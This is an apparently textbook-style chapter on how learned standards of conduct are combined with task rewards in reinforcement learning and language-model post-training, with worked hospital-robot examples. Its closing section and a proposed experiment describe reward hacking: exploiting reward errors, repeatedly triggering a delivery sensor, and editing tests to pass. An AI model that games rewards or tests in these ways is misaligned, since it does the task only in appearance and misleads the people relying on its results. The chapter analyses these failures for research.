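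Noothigattu and colleagues could have combined the objectives earlier, by adding the rewards or by pooling the demonstrations with recordings of the task policy. They waited until the policy stage for transparency. An observer can see which policy is acting, but not why it prefers one action to another. The designer still has to choose λ and put both rewards on a common scale.

The two value terms can also make the bandit choose badly, because each is calculated as if a single policy will act from then on. Suppose the ward door is one step from the junction, R_val is a penalty of 2.94 for entering, and the constrained policy takes the shortest route round. At the junction, a step towards the door incurs no penalty under R_val, since the constrained policy would turn back before entering. That step has the higher value under R_env, so the robot takes it. At the door, entering has a value of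 7 under R_env and stepping back has a value of 5, so the penalty makes the robot step back for any λ above about 0.41. At the junction, it then steps towards the door again for the same reason as before. If the context distinguishes the two places, the robot can go back and forth indefinitely. A policy trained on the sum of the rewards avoids this because it plans the whole trip.

### Orchestration in Pac-Man

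Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on Pac-Man, where the standard to learn was not eating ghosts. Each ghost is worth 200 points, and Pac-Man can eat ghosts only while they are "scared", for 40 frames after he swallows a special capsule. The demonstrator was a program trained with an extra penalty of 1,000 for each ghost it ate. It made a random move 3 per cent of the time, to imitate human error, and supplied 100 demonstrations.

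Over 100 games, the task policy scored 1,675.86 points on average. The constrained policy scored 1,268.52 and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. No player can score more than 1,370 without eating ghosts, so the constrained policy was within about 100 points of that maximum, and the orchestrator had little room to improve on it. A second policy is more useful when the demonstrator is poor at the task, and this demonstrator was not.

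The orchestrator's behaviour changed abruptly with λ, from eating many ghosts at 0.215 or below to eating almost none above 0.22. Noothigattu and colleagues don't derive this threshold, but a rough calculation from their weights comes close to it. The learned penalty for eating a ghost is about 930 when scaled to the same total weight as the game's reward. The immediate rewards then balance when 930λ = 200(1 − λ), which gives λ of about 0.18. The calculation ignores future value, which the bandit also counts, so an exact match is unlikely.

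At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the task policy otherwise. This is sensible, since Pac-Man can't break the rule when no ghost is scared. However, the context contained only a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so the designers had already selected the relevant information for the bandit. A hospital designer who doesn't know which facts matter to the couriers would need to include much more information in the context.

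Peschl and colleagues point out a further limitation, which their own method avoids: the agent learns from a single expert.

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) compares three other orchestrators. One takes the action with the highest expected return under either policy. Another averages the two policies' action probabilities. The third uses a psychological model of choice that attends to one randomly chosen objective at a time and accumulates preferences until it selects an action.

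The psychological model can make a compromise action the single most likely choice in cases where averaging can't. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Every weighted average gives the middle action a probability of 1/3, so it is never the single most likely choice. In 100 random grid worlds, this orchestrator reached the goal in fewer steps than averaging did and broke fewer constraints. The demonstrations came from a program that planned optimally, so the experiment doesn't show whether the orchestrator's trade-offs resemble human ones.

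*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests an orchestrator that would select or blend a virtue-oriented policy, a utilitarian policy and a policy bound by explicit rules.

### A price or a prohibition

An orchestrator that trades two rewards against each other can still favour breaking the standard if the reward for doing so is large enough. At λ = 0.4, the immediate rewards would favour eating ghosts again if the game gave more than 620 points for each. Similarly, the hospital robot with a penalty of 6.94 crosses the ward once the detour is long enough, whereas a prohibition would keep it out however long the detour was.

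*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a similar distinction in philosophy. Good and bad come in degrees and depend on the alternatives, while right and wrong do neither. A penalty resembles good and bad, since crossing the ward becomes acceptable once the alternative is bad enough.

If couriers go round equally often regardless of the detour's length, and also prefer the shorter of two harmless routes, they are probably keeping to a limit. No single penalty can reproduce this behaviour. A penalty large enough to send them round on 95 per cent of trips when the detour adds ten steps would make them cross on only about one trip in 7,600 when it adds four. They actually crossed on five trips in 100.

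Stating a prohibition explicitly doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it either. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) writes the rule against eating ghosts as an explicit norm, and a supervisor program tells the trained Pac-Man agent which rules are in force. The paper notes that Pac-Man may still eat a ghost. One difficulty is that ghosts move too, and a scared ghost can run into Pac-Man.

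### Training under a limit

The usual way to train an agent under a limit is to maximise its expected return under R_env while keeping its expected total cost at or below a budget d. The cost might be 1 for each ward crossing, or a function that the designer has inferred from demonstrations. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard conversion into a problem without a constraint:

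max over policies, min over μ ≥ 0, of [return − μ (cost − d)]

The number μ is the Lagrange multiplier used earlier to learn constraints. Training alternates between improving the policy on R_env minus μ times the cost and updating μ. The update raises μ when the cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d, but never below zero.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier μ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. The designer sets the budget, and training finds the penalty needed to meet it. The multiplier could therefore adjust to a building with a longer detour, which a stored correction could not do.

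Suppose the budget is 0.05 crossings per trip and the robot always takes whichever route is currently better. If μ starts at 0 and changes by the full difference between cost and budget, it rises by 0.95 per update while the robot crosses. After five updates μ reaches 4.75, and the robot starts going round. μ then falls by 0.05 per update until it is back to 4 after about 15 more updates, and the robot soon crosses again. Over time the robot crosses in one update out of 20, as the budget allows, but it never settles on a policy. With a budget of zero, μ could not fall, and the robot would go round permanently after the fifth update.

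Such oscillation also occurs in practice. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent breaks the constraint if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes overly cautious if the multiplier reacts too strongly. One remedy is to make the multiplier μ respond to the current violation and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated violation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. *LOCU* (2026) reports that training remains sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and to how fast the multiplier changes relative to the policy, so it often requires a lot of tuning.

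Fixed penalties need tuning too. *CSPO* (2026) notes that they often have to be large or specific to the problem, which can make the agent overly conservative. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) adds that penalties don't guarantee strict compliance.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for using constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. A penalty coefficient sets a trade-off rather than the level the designer wants, so finding a good one takes repeated training runs. In their example, finding the coefficient that makes half of a neural network's parameters zero took seven runs, whereas a constrained method can reach that level in one. They also argue that it is easier to hold people to a budget. Anyone can check whether the robot crosses on more than 5 per cent of trips, but a designer can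 pass off lowering a coefficient as routine tuning.

The multiplier method is likely to be harder to tune in reinforcement learning than in their classification test, where it hit its target with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. That test used supervised learning on fixed data, but in reinforcement learning each change of policy changes the data from which the agent estimates its cost. This difference could explain why the test result seems to contradict *LOCU*.

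A multiplier doesn't necessarily find the compromises that a weighted sum misses. With a disturbance budget of 2, the best single route is the earlier side corridor, which no value of μ selects, but the basic method alternates between crossing and going round, and crosses on 68 per cent of trips. Like the coin toss between those routes, this protects the patients only on average. Ramirez and colleagues show that a multiplier with enough damping can reach such a compromise in a small problem with one continuous variable, but the hospital has three separate routes, with no options in between that the method could adjust towards.

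A strict limit may also be impossible to meet. If building work closes the detour and the budget is zero, a robot that must deliver has no permitted route, and μ grows without bound. With a fixed penalty of 6.94, the robot would still deliver the medicine.

### Putting one reward first

The two rewards can be ranked in strict priority order, which requires no weight, multiplier or budget. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an agent to maximise one reward, then to maximise a second among the policies that maximise the first. If R_val comes first and penalises only crossing the ward, the robot considers only routes that avoid the ward and uses R_env to choose the shortest.

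This removes several of the weighted sum's ambiguities. Doubling R_val, or changing it in any other way that keeps the same policies optimal, makes no difference. But R_env affects the choice only when several policies tie for first place, and exact ties are rare when a neural network has learned the reward. If the network gave 0.001 more for passing a particular window, the robot would walk any distance to pass it.

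The designer can avoid this by counting every policy above some threshold as good enough, but must then again choose a number. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that earlier methods for priority orderings were heuristics without guarantees, and that the agent sometimes failed to reach the goal. The Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning uses to calculate the value of a state from the values of the next ones, doesn't apply to these methods. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, however, proves that its own algorithms converge.

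Rossi and Mattei summarise a softer kind of priority for single decisions. The agent follows its own preferences if they are close enough to a stated set of ethical priorities. Otherwise, it goes down its list of preferences until it finds an acceptable compromise. The designer sets one threshold for "close enough" and another for "acceptable".

### Scaling the task reward by past conduct

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) uses both a prohibition and a penalty. The designer writes down the mandatory rules, such as speed limits, and the agent can't break them because the system replaces any forbidden action with the closest permitted one. The social norms come from a model trained on recorded behaviour, which gives a set of acceptable actions in each state. The agent can break these norms, but doing so lowers its reputation, a number w between 0 and 1.

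A serious violation sets w to 0. Each compliant action then raises it by

α(e^w − 1) + 0.001

up to a maximum of 1, so recovery is slow at first. The agent receives w × r when the task reward r is positive and (2 − w) × r when it is negative. An agent with no reputation therefore gets nothing for success and pays double for each step. With α = 10, it needs four compliant actions to recover, and with α = 0.1 it needs 45.

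Varys and colleagues illustrate the choice of α in a grid where the norm is to stay off the lawn. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. The table gives the discounted return for three routes.

| Actions needed to recover | Most lawn | Some lawn | No lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

An agent that breaks no norms always has full reputation, so the return for keeping off the lawn is the same at any α. The designer can lower α until this compliant route is best and stop there, and lowering it too far doesn't reduce that return. Raising λ too far, by contrast, makes an agent neglect its task.

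However, the size of the penalty depends on when the violation happens. Suppose the ward takes up the middle two of the four steps in a crossing, and the robot recovers in four compliant actions. It then arrives with almost no reputation, so its return falls from 6 to about −5, a loss of 11 points. If the destination were ten steps further on, the robot would recover before delivering and lose slightly under 5 points for the same crossing. Both crossings disturb the patients equally. Making recovery take longer than the whole trip prevents the agent from escaping the penalty this way.

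The main test was a simulated road junction. Simulated drivers, which stood in for people, crossed it in 217 to 225 actions. With α = 0.1, the agent took 225 on average. With only the mandatory rules, it accelerated aggressively and took about 150. With only the learned norms, it took about 160 and did not give way. This last result supports writing down safety rules instead of relying on a model to learn which norms matter most.

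Varys and colleagues also report no statistically significant difference between their agent and the simulated drivers (p = 0.42). This does not show that the two behave alike, and the test covered only one junction.

HAVA doesn't infer a reward from the recordings, so the scale of R_val is no longer a problem. But it ignores how often people do something, so any recorded behaviour that the mandatory rules permit can count as acceptable. The couriers' five crossings might be enough to make crossing the ward acceptable. Like a copied policy, the learned norms are also tied to particular states, so they may be unreliable in places where nobody made recordings.

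### Norms learned from stories

The second source of guidance can be a model trained without demonstrations of the agent's task. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses a language model trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. Given a sentence describing an action, the model produces one score for acceptable behaviour and another for unacceptable behaviour.

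They tried three ways of combining these scores with the task reward, R_env. The first multiplies the reward by the acceptable score, and the second multiplies it by the difference between the two scores. The third, policy shaping, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the difference to adjust the task policy's choice of action at each step.

The agents acted in three text-based worlds. In one, a superhero can stop a bank robbery by persuasion or, in fewer steps, by violence. An ordinary agent learned to favour violence, while the agents with multiplied rewards almost always chose persuasion. The agents that used policy shaping favoured persuasion less consistently.

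In another environment, the agent is a postal clerk that earns rewards for stamping forms and loses some of them by stopping to help customers. Multiplying the reward produced almost no helping. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the extra reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. The formula may also have contributed, since multiplying a reward of zero gives zero however kind the action is. HAVA has the same limitation, because scaling the task reward can discourage bad conduct but can't directly reward help that earns no task reward. Policy shaping produced helpful behaviour, but the agent earned only about 40 per cent of the highest task score.

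The comic strip was an unreliable guide to these worlds. On average, the model scored "annoy teammates", "make fun of others" and "shoot robbers" as more acceptable than unacceptable, but "go south" as more unacceptable than acceptable. The wording of the action descriptions also affected the agent's behavior. Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of each action, and in the superhero world the agent behaved well with two sets of descriptions but mixed good and bad conduct with the other.

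A hospital could use such a model without first recording any couriers, and would not have to infer standards from behaviour. But the comic strip reflects the manners of one society at one time, as Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge, and the robot would still need someone to describe each of its actions in words. The same trip can be described as "takes the shortest route to deliver urgent medicine" or "walks through a room of sleeping patients".

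## Using an imitation of the experts as the reward, including in language models

A designer can't add a copied policy to R_env directly, because the policy consists of probabilities and R_env of points, but taking the logarithm of the probabilities converts them to points. If an expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, the log-probability of each action equals the reward, apart from its scale and a potential-based shaping term. A designer with a good imitation of the couriers may therefore not need to infer R_val.

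### The log-probability of an action as a reward

The method that Chen and colleagues used to correct a robot with an unknown reward already relies on half of this result. For an expert of this kind,

α log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where α is the weight of the entropy bonus, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, and V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α) is the expected return from s onwards, with bonuses included. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, so

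α log π_E(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

The last two terms are potential shaping with V as the potential, which is harmless in the sum with R_env.

The couriers go round the ward in 95 of 100 trips. With α = 1, which corresponds to β = 1, the log-probability is −0.05 for the detour and −3.00 for crossing, a difference of 2.94, the same as with IRL. Adding R_env gives 1.95 for the detour and 3.00 for crossing, so the robot crosses, as it did when the designer added an inferred reward with equal weights.

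This shortcut has the weaknesses of a copied policy, since the probabilities may mislead the robot in a rebuilt hospital and are guesses in corridors where no courier walked. Like maximum entropy IRL, it also needs experts who sometimes take the worse option. If the couriers had never crossed, one copy might give crossing a probability of one in a thousand, a penalty of 6.9, while a second copy might give it one in a million, a penalty of 13.8. A hundred recorded detours would give little evidence for choosing between them.

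### Residual Q-learning

Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, use the identity to adapt an imitated policy to an extra reward. The target reward is the demonstrators' unknown reward, multiplied by a weight ω, plus a reward the designer specifies. The researchers do not infer the unknown reward first, noting that practical IRL may perform worse than imitation in some environments.

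Their method learns only the part of the Q-values that the imitation doesn't supply. If Q̂ stands for the Q-values under the combined reward, the residual is Q_R = Q̂ − ωQ. Substituting the identity into the standard update for Q̂ makes every term in the unknown reward cancel. With R_env as the stated reward, what remains is

Q_R(s, a) ← R_env(s, a) + γE[α̂ log Σ exp((Q_R(s′, a′) + ω′ log π_E(a′|s′)) / α̂)]

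The sum runs over the next actions a′, α̂ is the entropy weight of the new policy, and ω′ = ωα. The designer has to tune ω in any case, so it does no extra harm that α is unknown. The new policy takes each action with probability proportional to

exp((Q_R(s, a) + ω′ log π_E(a|s)) / α̂)

At the junction before the ward, Q_R is 6 for crossing and 2 for the detour, provided no real choices follow. With ω′ and α̂ both at 1, crossing scores 0.05 × exp(6) = 20.2 and the detour scores 0.95 × exp(2) = 7.0, so the robot takes the detour in 26 per cent of trips. This is the same figure as in the earlier double-counting example, and it has the same cause if the couriers already weigh their steps.

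Li and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. For each task, they trained an agent, trained a second policy to imitate that agent, and then customised the second policy to meet an added requirement.

| Task | Added requirement and its measure | Requirement, before → after | Success at the original task, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Stay central (average distance from the centre) | 0.19 → 0.07 | 100% → 100% |
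| Driving up a mountain | Avoid negative actions (number per episode) | 64.4 → 41.1 | 100% → 100% |
| Motorway driving | Keep to the right (0 is the left lane, 1 the right) | 0.50 → 0.99 | 96% → 93% |
| Parking | Don't touch the lines (share of episodes) | 11% → 66% | 71% → 84% |

The parking result is odd because adding a requirement improved performance on the original task. Li and colleagues suggest that the imitation had trouble stopping exactly in the space, and that the penalty for touching the lines kept the car inside it.

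The designer could instead give any reinforcement learning algorithm the stated reward plus ω′ log π_E, which Li and colleagues prove is equivalent. But when they tried this in the parking task with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, it failed to find a working policy. Penalizing divergence from the imitated policy also failed there. They think putting the log-probability into the reward makes the Q-values harder to learn. Residual Q-learning keeps the log-probability out of what the network has to learn.

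In these experiments, the imitation supplied the skill and the designer wrote down the standard, such as keeping to the right, which is the reverse of the hospital case. The formula works with either arrangement, but evidence from one may not apply to the other. Li and colleagues warn that the imitation has to be accurate wherever the new policy goes, not only where the demonstrators went. A rule about lanes mostly narrows what a car does, but a reward for fast delivery gives the robot a reason to try routes that no courier used, where the imitation is least reliable.

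To make up for a poor imitation, they also add some obvious goals of the original task, such as avoiding collisions, to the stated reward. In the hospital, this would mean manually specifying a small penalty for waking patients and using the imitation for the rest.

The method also works without further training if the designer has a model of the environment. Li and colleagues used a tree search that looks ahead from the current state, and on the motorway it did about as well as the trained version. The search used a perfect simulator, which a hospital wouldn't have. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) extends the idea to continuous actions. At each step it samples plans from the existing policy and scores them by their log-probability plus the added reward. The paper reports that this customised GT Sophy 1.0, a champion-level agent for a racing game, while it was driving.

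### Residual policy gradient

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy directly in the direction that raises its return, and language-model training relies on them heavily. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, bring the residual approach to these methods by training on the reward

R_env(s, a) + ω′ log π_E(a|s) − α̂ log π(a|s)

where π is the policy in training. The middle term rewards the agent for doing what the imitated policy would do, and the last is the entropy bonus.

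They tested it on three simulated robots. Each robot's original task was to move forwards, and the extra reward was for limiting the angle of a leg joint (Half-Cheetah), jumping higher (Hopper) or moving sideways (Ant). The table gives the total of both rewards.

| Policy | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, unchanged | 5,357 | 5,134 | 4,875 |
| Trained further on the extra reward alone | −1,314 | 3,715 | 4,341 |
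| Extra reward with an ordinary divergence penalty | 5,419 | 3,864 | 4,019 |
| Residual policy gradient | 5,488 | 4,401 | 5,568 |
| Trained on both true rewards | 5,556 | 5,143 | 6,185 |

On Hopper, the residual method did worse than leaving the policy unchanged. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the original policies not fitting the method's assumption that an agent is optimal for its reward plus an entropy bonus, even though the policies were trained by reinforcement learning. Human couriers would probably fit this assumption less well.

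In Ant, the total reward improved even though the reward for moving forwards, which the log-probability term was supposed to protect, fell from 4,581 to 1,341. The agent trained on both true rewards kept 3,543. If the original policy had encoded a hospital's standards, the robot would have lost most of them while its total still improved. A designer who uses this method should therefore measure the two rewards separately, as Wang and colleagues did.

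The ordinary divergence penalty is the special case in which ω′ and α̂ are equal. Wang and colleagues recommend setting them separately, and their method beat the ordinary penalty on all three robots. But on Ant, their method gave the log-probability 100 times as much weight as the ordinary penalty did. They report only one setting of the ordinary penalty for each robot, so a larger penalty might have closed some of the gap.

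### The divergence penalty in language-model training

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process without a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each transition adds that token to the text. In this description, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the next token of demonstration answers, is behaviour cloning.

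Developers often follow this imitation with reinforcement learning on a task reward, such as a point for each correct answer, and penalise the model for diverging from the imitation. If κ is the size of the penalty and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, training maximises

E[R_env] − κ D(π, π_E) = E[R_env + κ log π_E − κ log π]

The right-hand side is the residual reward with ω′ and α̂ both equal to κ. The penalty therefore acts as an expert reward plus an entropy bonus. For an answer y to a prompt x, the best policy is

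π(y|x) ∝ π_E(y|x) × exp(R_env(x, y) / κ)

Each answer starts with its imitated probability, and the task reward then scales it up or down. The same formula gives the hospital robot's behaviour at different values of κ:

| κ | Trips round the ward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 10 | 93% |
| No limit | 95% |

The penalty serves the same purpose as the weight λ. With α = 1, κ corresponds to λ = κ / (1 + κ), so κ = 4 is equivalent to λ = 0.8. The robot is equally likely to take either route at κ = 1.36, which matches the earlier threshold of 0.58 for λ.

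No value of κ makes the robot go round more often than the couriers do, because R_env always favours crossing and a larger κ only reduces its influence. At κ = 4 the robot still crosses two and a half times as often as the couriers. Setting the two weights separately, as Wang and colleagues propose, removes this limit. With ω′ = 4 and α̂ = 1, the robot would cross about once in 2,400 trips, which would suit a designer who thinks the couriers' five crossings were mistakes.

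An answer is almost prohibited if the imitation gives it a very small probability. If that probability is one in a million, the answer needs a reward about 13.8κ higher than the rest to become as likely as all of them together. If it is exactly zero, no reward can make the answer possible. This is useful for answers that the experts avoided on principle, but it is a drawback for good answers that they never thought of, since one reason for using R_env was to let the agent surpass the experts.

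People usually explain the penalty as a way to keep a model from drifting too far from its starting point. Wang and colleagues argue that training with the penalty also maximises the sum of the human writers' own reward and the added one, provided that the writers choose their words as a noisily rational expert would and the starting model imitates them well. They don't test this on a language model.

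Even if the argument is right, this reward may not represent expert values. A language model learns from an enormous range of text before it learns from chosen demonstrations, so its probabilities reflect many people who were not selected for their standards. The penalty also depends only on how improbable the text is, so it penalizes an unusual turn of phrase as much as a breach of professional confidence if the imitation model assigns them the same probability.

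Language models avoid one problem that the hospital robot has. Appending a token works the same way for every prompt, so the dynamics can't change and leave the shaping terms uncancelled. But the dynamics can change once a model uses tools or talks to people, because these may respond differently than they did in the demonstrations.

The identity can also recover a correction term. If training with a penalty κ has changed a model from π_E to π, then κ log(π / π_E) is the reward that the training added, up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on people's choices between two answers, relies on this. It adjusts the model until the ratio is higher for the answers that people preferred, without fitting a separate reward. Wang and colleagues point out that its formula is the same as the residual reward.

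### Reading a reward from an imitation of text

The identity is exact for the experts' true policy, but a model trained to predict the experts' next token only approximates that policy. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rewards taken from such a model indicate the quality of its answers.

They compared plain imitation with an IRL method whose training loss, for each token in the demonstrations, is

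−log π + c × (log π + V(s) − γV(s′))²

The first term is plain imitation. By the identity, the expression in brackets is the model's implied reward, so the second term discourages large implied rewards and ties each token to the text that follows. Setting c to zero gives plain imitation. The method can learn from a fixed set of demonstrations. On the smallest model, each update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for plain imitation.

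Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a PaLM 2 model on summaries, school mathematics problems and, for PaLM 2, English-to-German translation. The IRL method did as well as plain imitation or slightly better, and its answers varied more. They then added up the implied reward over each generated answer and measured its rank correlation with the task's usual score, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order.

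| Task and score | Plain imitation | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (overlap with a reference summary) | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Translation (overlap with a reference translation) | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| Mathematics (correct final answer) | −0.02 | 0.17 |

The rewards from plain imitation were useless by this measure. This version of the IRL method also trained on some of the model's own answers, which helped it tell them apart from the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues found this important for consistent results.

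The contrast may overstate the failure of plain imitation, because the correlations cover answers to many different prompts, and shaping can add a different amount to the reward for each prompt without changing what the model writes. Comparing answers to the same prompt would be fairer. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities rank its answers well. Wulfmeier and colleagues studied the rewards only by these correlations, and did not add a task reward or train a new model on these rewards.

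### Learning an explicit reward for a language model

Sun and van der Schaar's survey explains that supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything the demonstrators wrote, because it minimises the divergence of the model from the demonstrations in one direction. A separately learned reward could add a penalty for writing what the demonstrators would not. Adversarial training with the same reward formula as adversarial IRL applies this penalty by minimising the divergence in the other direction.

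The second seems closer to what a standard of conduct requires, since the worry is that the model will do things the experts would never do. The drawback is that the model may drop some of the experts' less common good answers. The survey derives both results but reports no experiment that compares them on conduct. It also notes that having a reward is useful in practice because a developer can generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest, without further training.

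Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, put the adversarial approach to work on reasoning. They start with questions and expert answers, without the experts' reasoning. A single language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it sees that answer beside the expert's and says which is the expert's, or declares a tie. Training repeats these steps:

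1. The policy writes several answers to each question.
2. The critic compares each of them with the expert's answer.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller amount for a tie.
4. The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and a smaller amount for a tie.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model on both rewards, with a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

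They trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath consists of harder mathematical problems, and the third task is writing poems. For comparison, they trained other models with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Poetry has no verifier, so they used GPT-5 to judge how often the model's poem was better than the expert's.

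| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Best alternative without a verifier | Learned critic | Verifier as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems that beat the expert's, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

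The alternatives included direct preference optimisation, which treated the expert's answer as the preferred one, and a reward based on the probability the model gave to the expert's answer. The second, which resembles the log-probability identity, was the best alternative on DeepMath but scored only 2.2 per cent on Countdown, about the same as the untrained model.

The critic needed a lot of engineering. On the smallest DeepMath model, accuracy fell from 41.3 to 36.9 per cent when the critic judged answers singly instead of in pairs, and to 35.4 per cent without a store of old answers to keep it from forgetting earlier mistakes. The trained critic could also pick the best of several answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers, the smallest model reached 53.6 per cent.

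During training, the critic always receives an expert's answer to the same question. Its output is therefore harder to reuse than a penalty for crossing a ward, which applies to any trip. Cai and colleagues list a more interpretable reward as future work.

They also kept the critic and the verifier separate. Mathematics would be a convenient place to combine them, because the verifier could reward correct answers while the critic rewarded whatever else the experts do well, such as explaining each step. The results show that a learned reward can partly replace a task reward, but not whether using both is better than using the task reward alone.

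### Standards of conduct as opposed to skill

These three works on language models measure correct answers, overlap with reference texts, variety, and the quality of poems, which GPT-5 judged on literary merit and on how well they followed the prompt. None of the three tests whether a model learned standards of conduct from its demonstrations. In the robot experiments, the designers wrote the added requirement themselves and used the original policy for skill.

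A model's success at imitating experts' skill is weak evidence that it has learned their standards of conduct. Every expert answer to a mathematical problem shows skill, but professional standards matter mainly in the few cases where breaking them would bring some advantage. Demonstrations may include hardly any such cases, as with the recordings from a well-run hospital. The decision that matters may also take up only a few of the thousands of tokens in a long answer, so a model can imitate the experts closely on average and still get that decision wrong.

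A direct test would need demonstrations in which experts give up some task reward to keep a standard. For example, programmers might report that an automatic test is faulty when they could have edited it to pass. The developer would train the imitating model on a reward for passing tests, at several values of κ, and count how often it edits the tests. Repeating this with a model that was not trained on the demonstrations would show how much they reduced the editing.

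## How errors in either reward are exploited during training

A reward can score every trip the couriers made almost correctly and still teach the robot bad routes, because training searches for the routes with the highest score, including routes where the score is wrong.

Suppose the hospital opens a new corridor that cuts the trip to 3 steps, then puts beds in it because the ward is full. The learned correction is a penalty of 6.94 for entering the ward, so it doesn't apply to the corridor. In the last column of the table, the same penalty applies wherever patients are sleeping, which is what the couriers care about.

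| Route | R_env | R_env plus the learned correction | Couriers' own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New corridor | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Across the ward | 6 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Round the ward | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The robot takes the corridor on every trip, although the couriers would prefer the detour. The corridor is the best route under R_env and incurs no penalty under R_val, so no λ below 1 makes the robot choose the detour. The recordings did not reveal this problem because every sleeping patient was in the ward, and a penalty for the ward explained the trips as well as a penalty for disturbing patients.

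When a neural network computes the reward, its errors in unrecorded places are more like random noise. Suppose it scores 100 new routes that are all equally good, and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring route is overrated by about 2.5 points on average. With 10,000 routes, it is overrated by about 3.9 points. A better optimiser finds larger errors because it searches more routes.

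The robot can also exploit mistakes in R_env. Suppose the designer detects deliveries with a sensor on the robot's medicine hatch, and R_env gives 10 points whenever the hatch opens at the destination. The robot can open the hatch repeatedly, gaining a net 9 points each time. No courier ever did this, so R_val doesn't penalize it.

### Training a fresh agent on a learned reward

Adversarial IRL trains a reward and a policy together, and the policy can behave well even if another policy trained on the same reward would behave poorly. To check the reward, a designer can freeze it and train a new agent on it from scratch.

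*Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) tested adversarial IRL on a simulated car between two hills. A flag on one hill earned 100 points and a decoy on the other lost 100. When the flag was always on the same hill, the best runs were near-optimal. When it switched hills at random, adversarial IRL could not reliably find a good policy even from 100 demonstrations. Training a new policy on the learned reward failed from most random starting points, even where the policy trained alongside that reward had done well. The paper's charts plot the best of five runs, so they understate how often training failed.

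Gleave and Habryka attribute the failures to the reward network overfitting to the policy it trained with. This probably happens because the policy makes fewer beginner's mistakes as it improves, so the discriminator trains on fewer of them and its scores for them become unreliable. A new agent starts by making those mistakes. Peschl and colleagues cite this result alongside the similar drop they found with MORAL, and they expect solving the problem to take significant progress in IRL with neural networks.

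*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) trained poker agents on learned rewards and played them against a standard agent trained on the game's payout. Over a million tournaments, the agent trained on a reward from adversarial IRL lost 0.69 big blinds per hand, while one whose reward also used supervised guidance from expert data won 0.10. This shows that the plain adversarial reward was bad to train on, but not whether it ever worked well for the policy trained alongside it.

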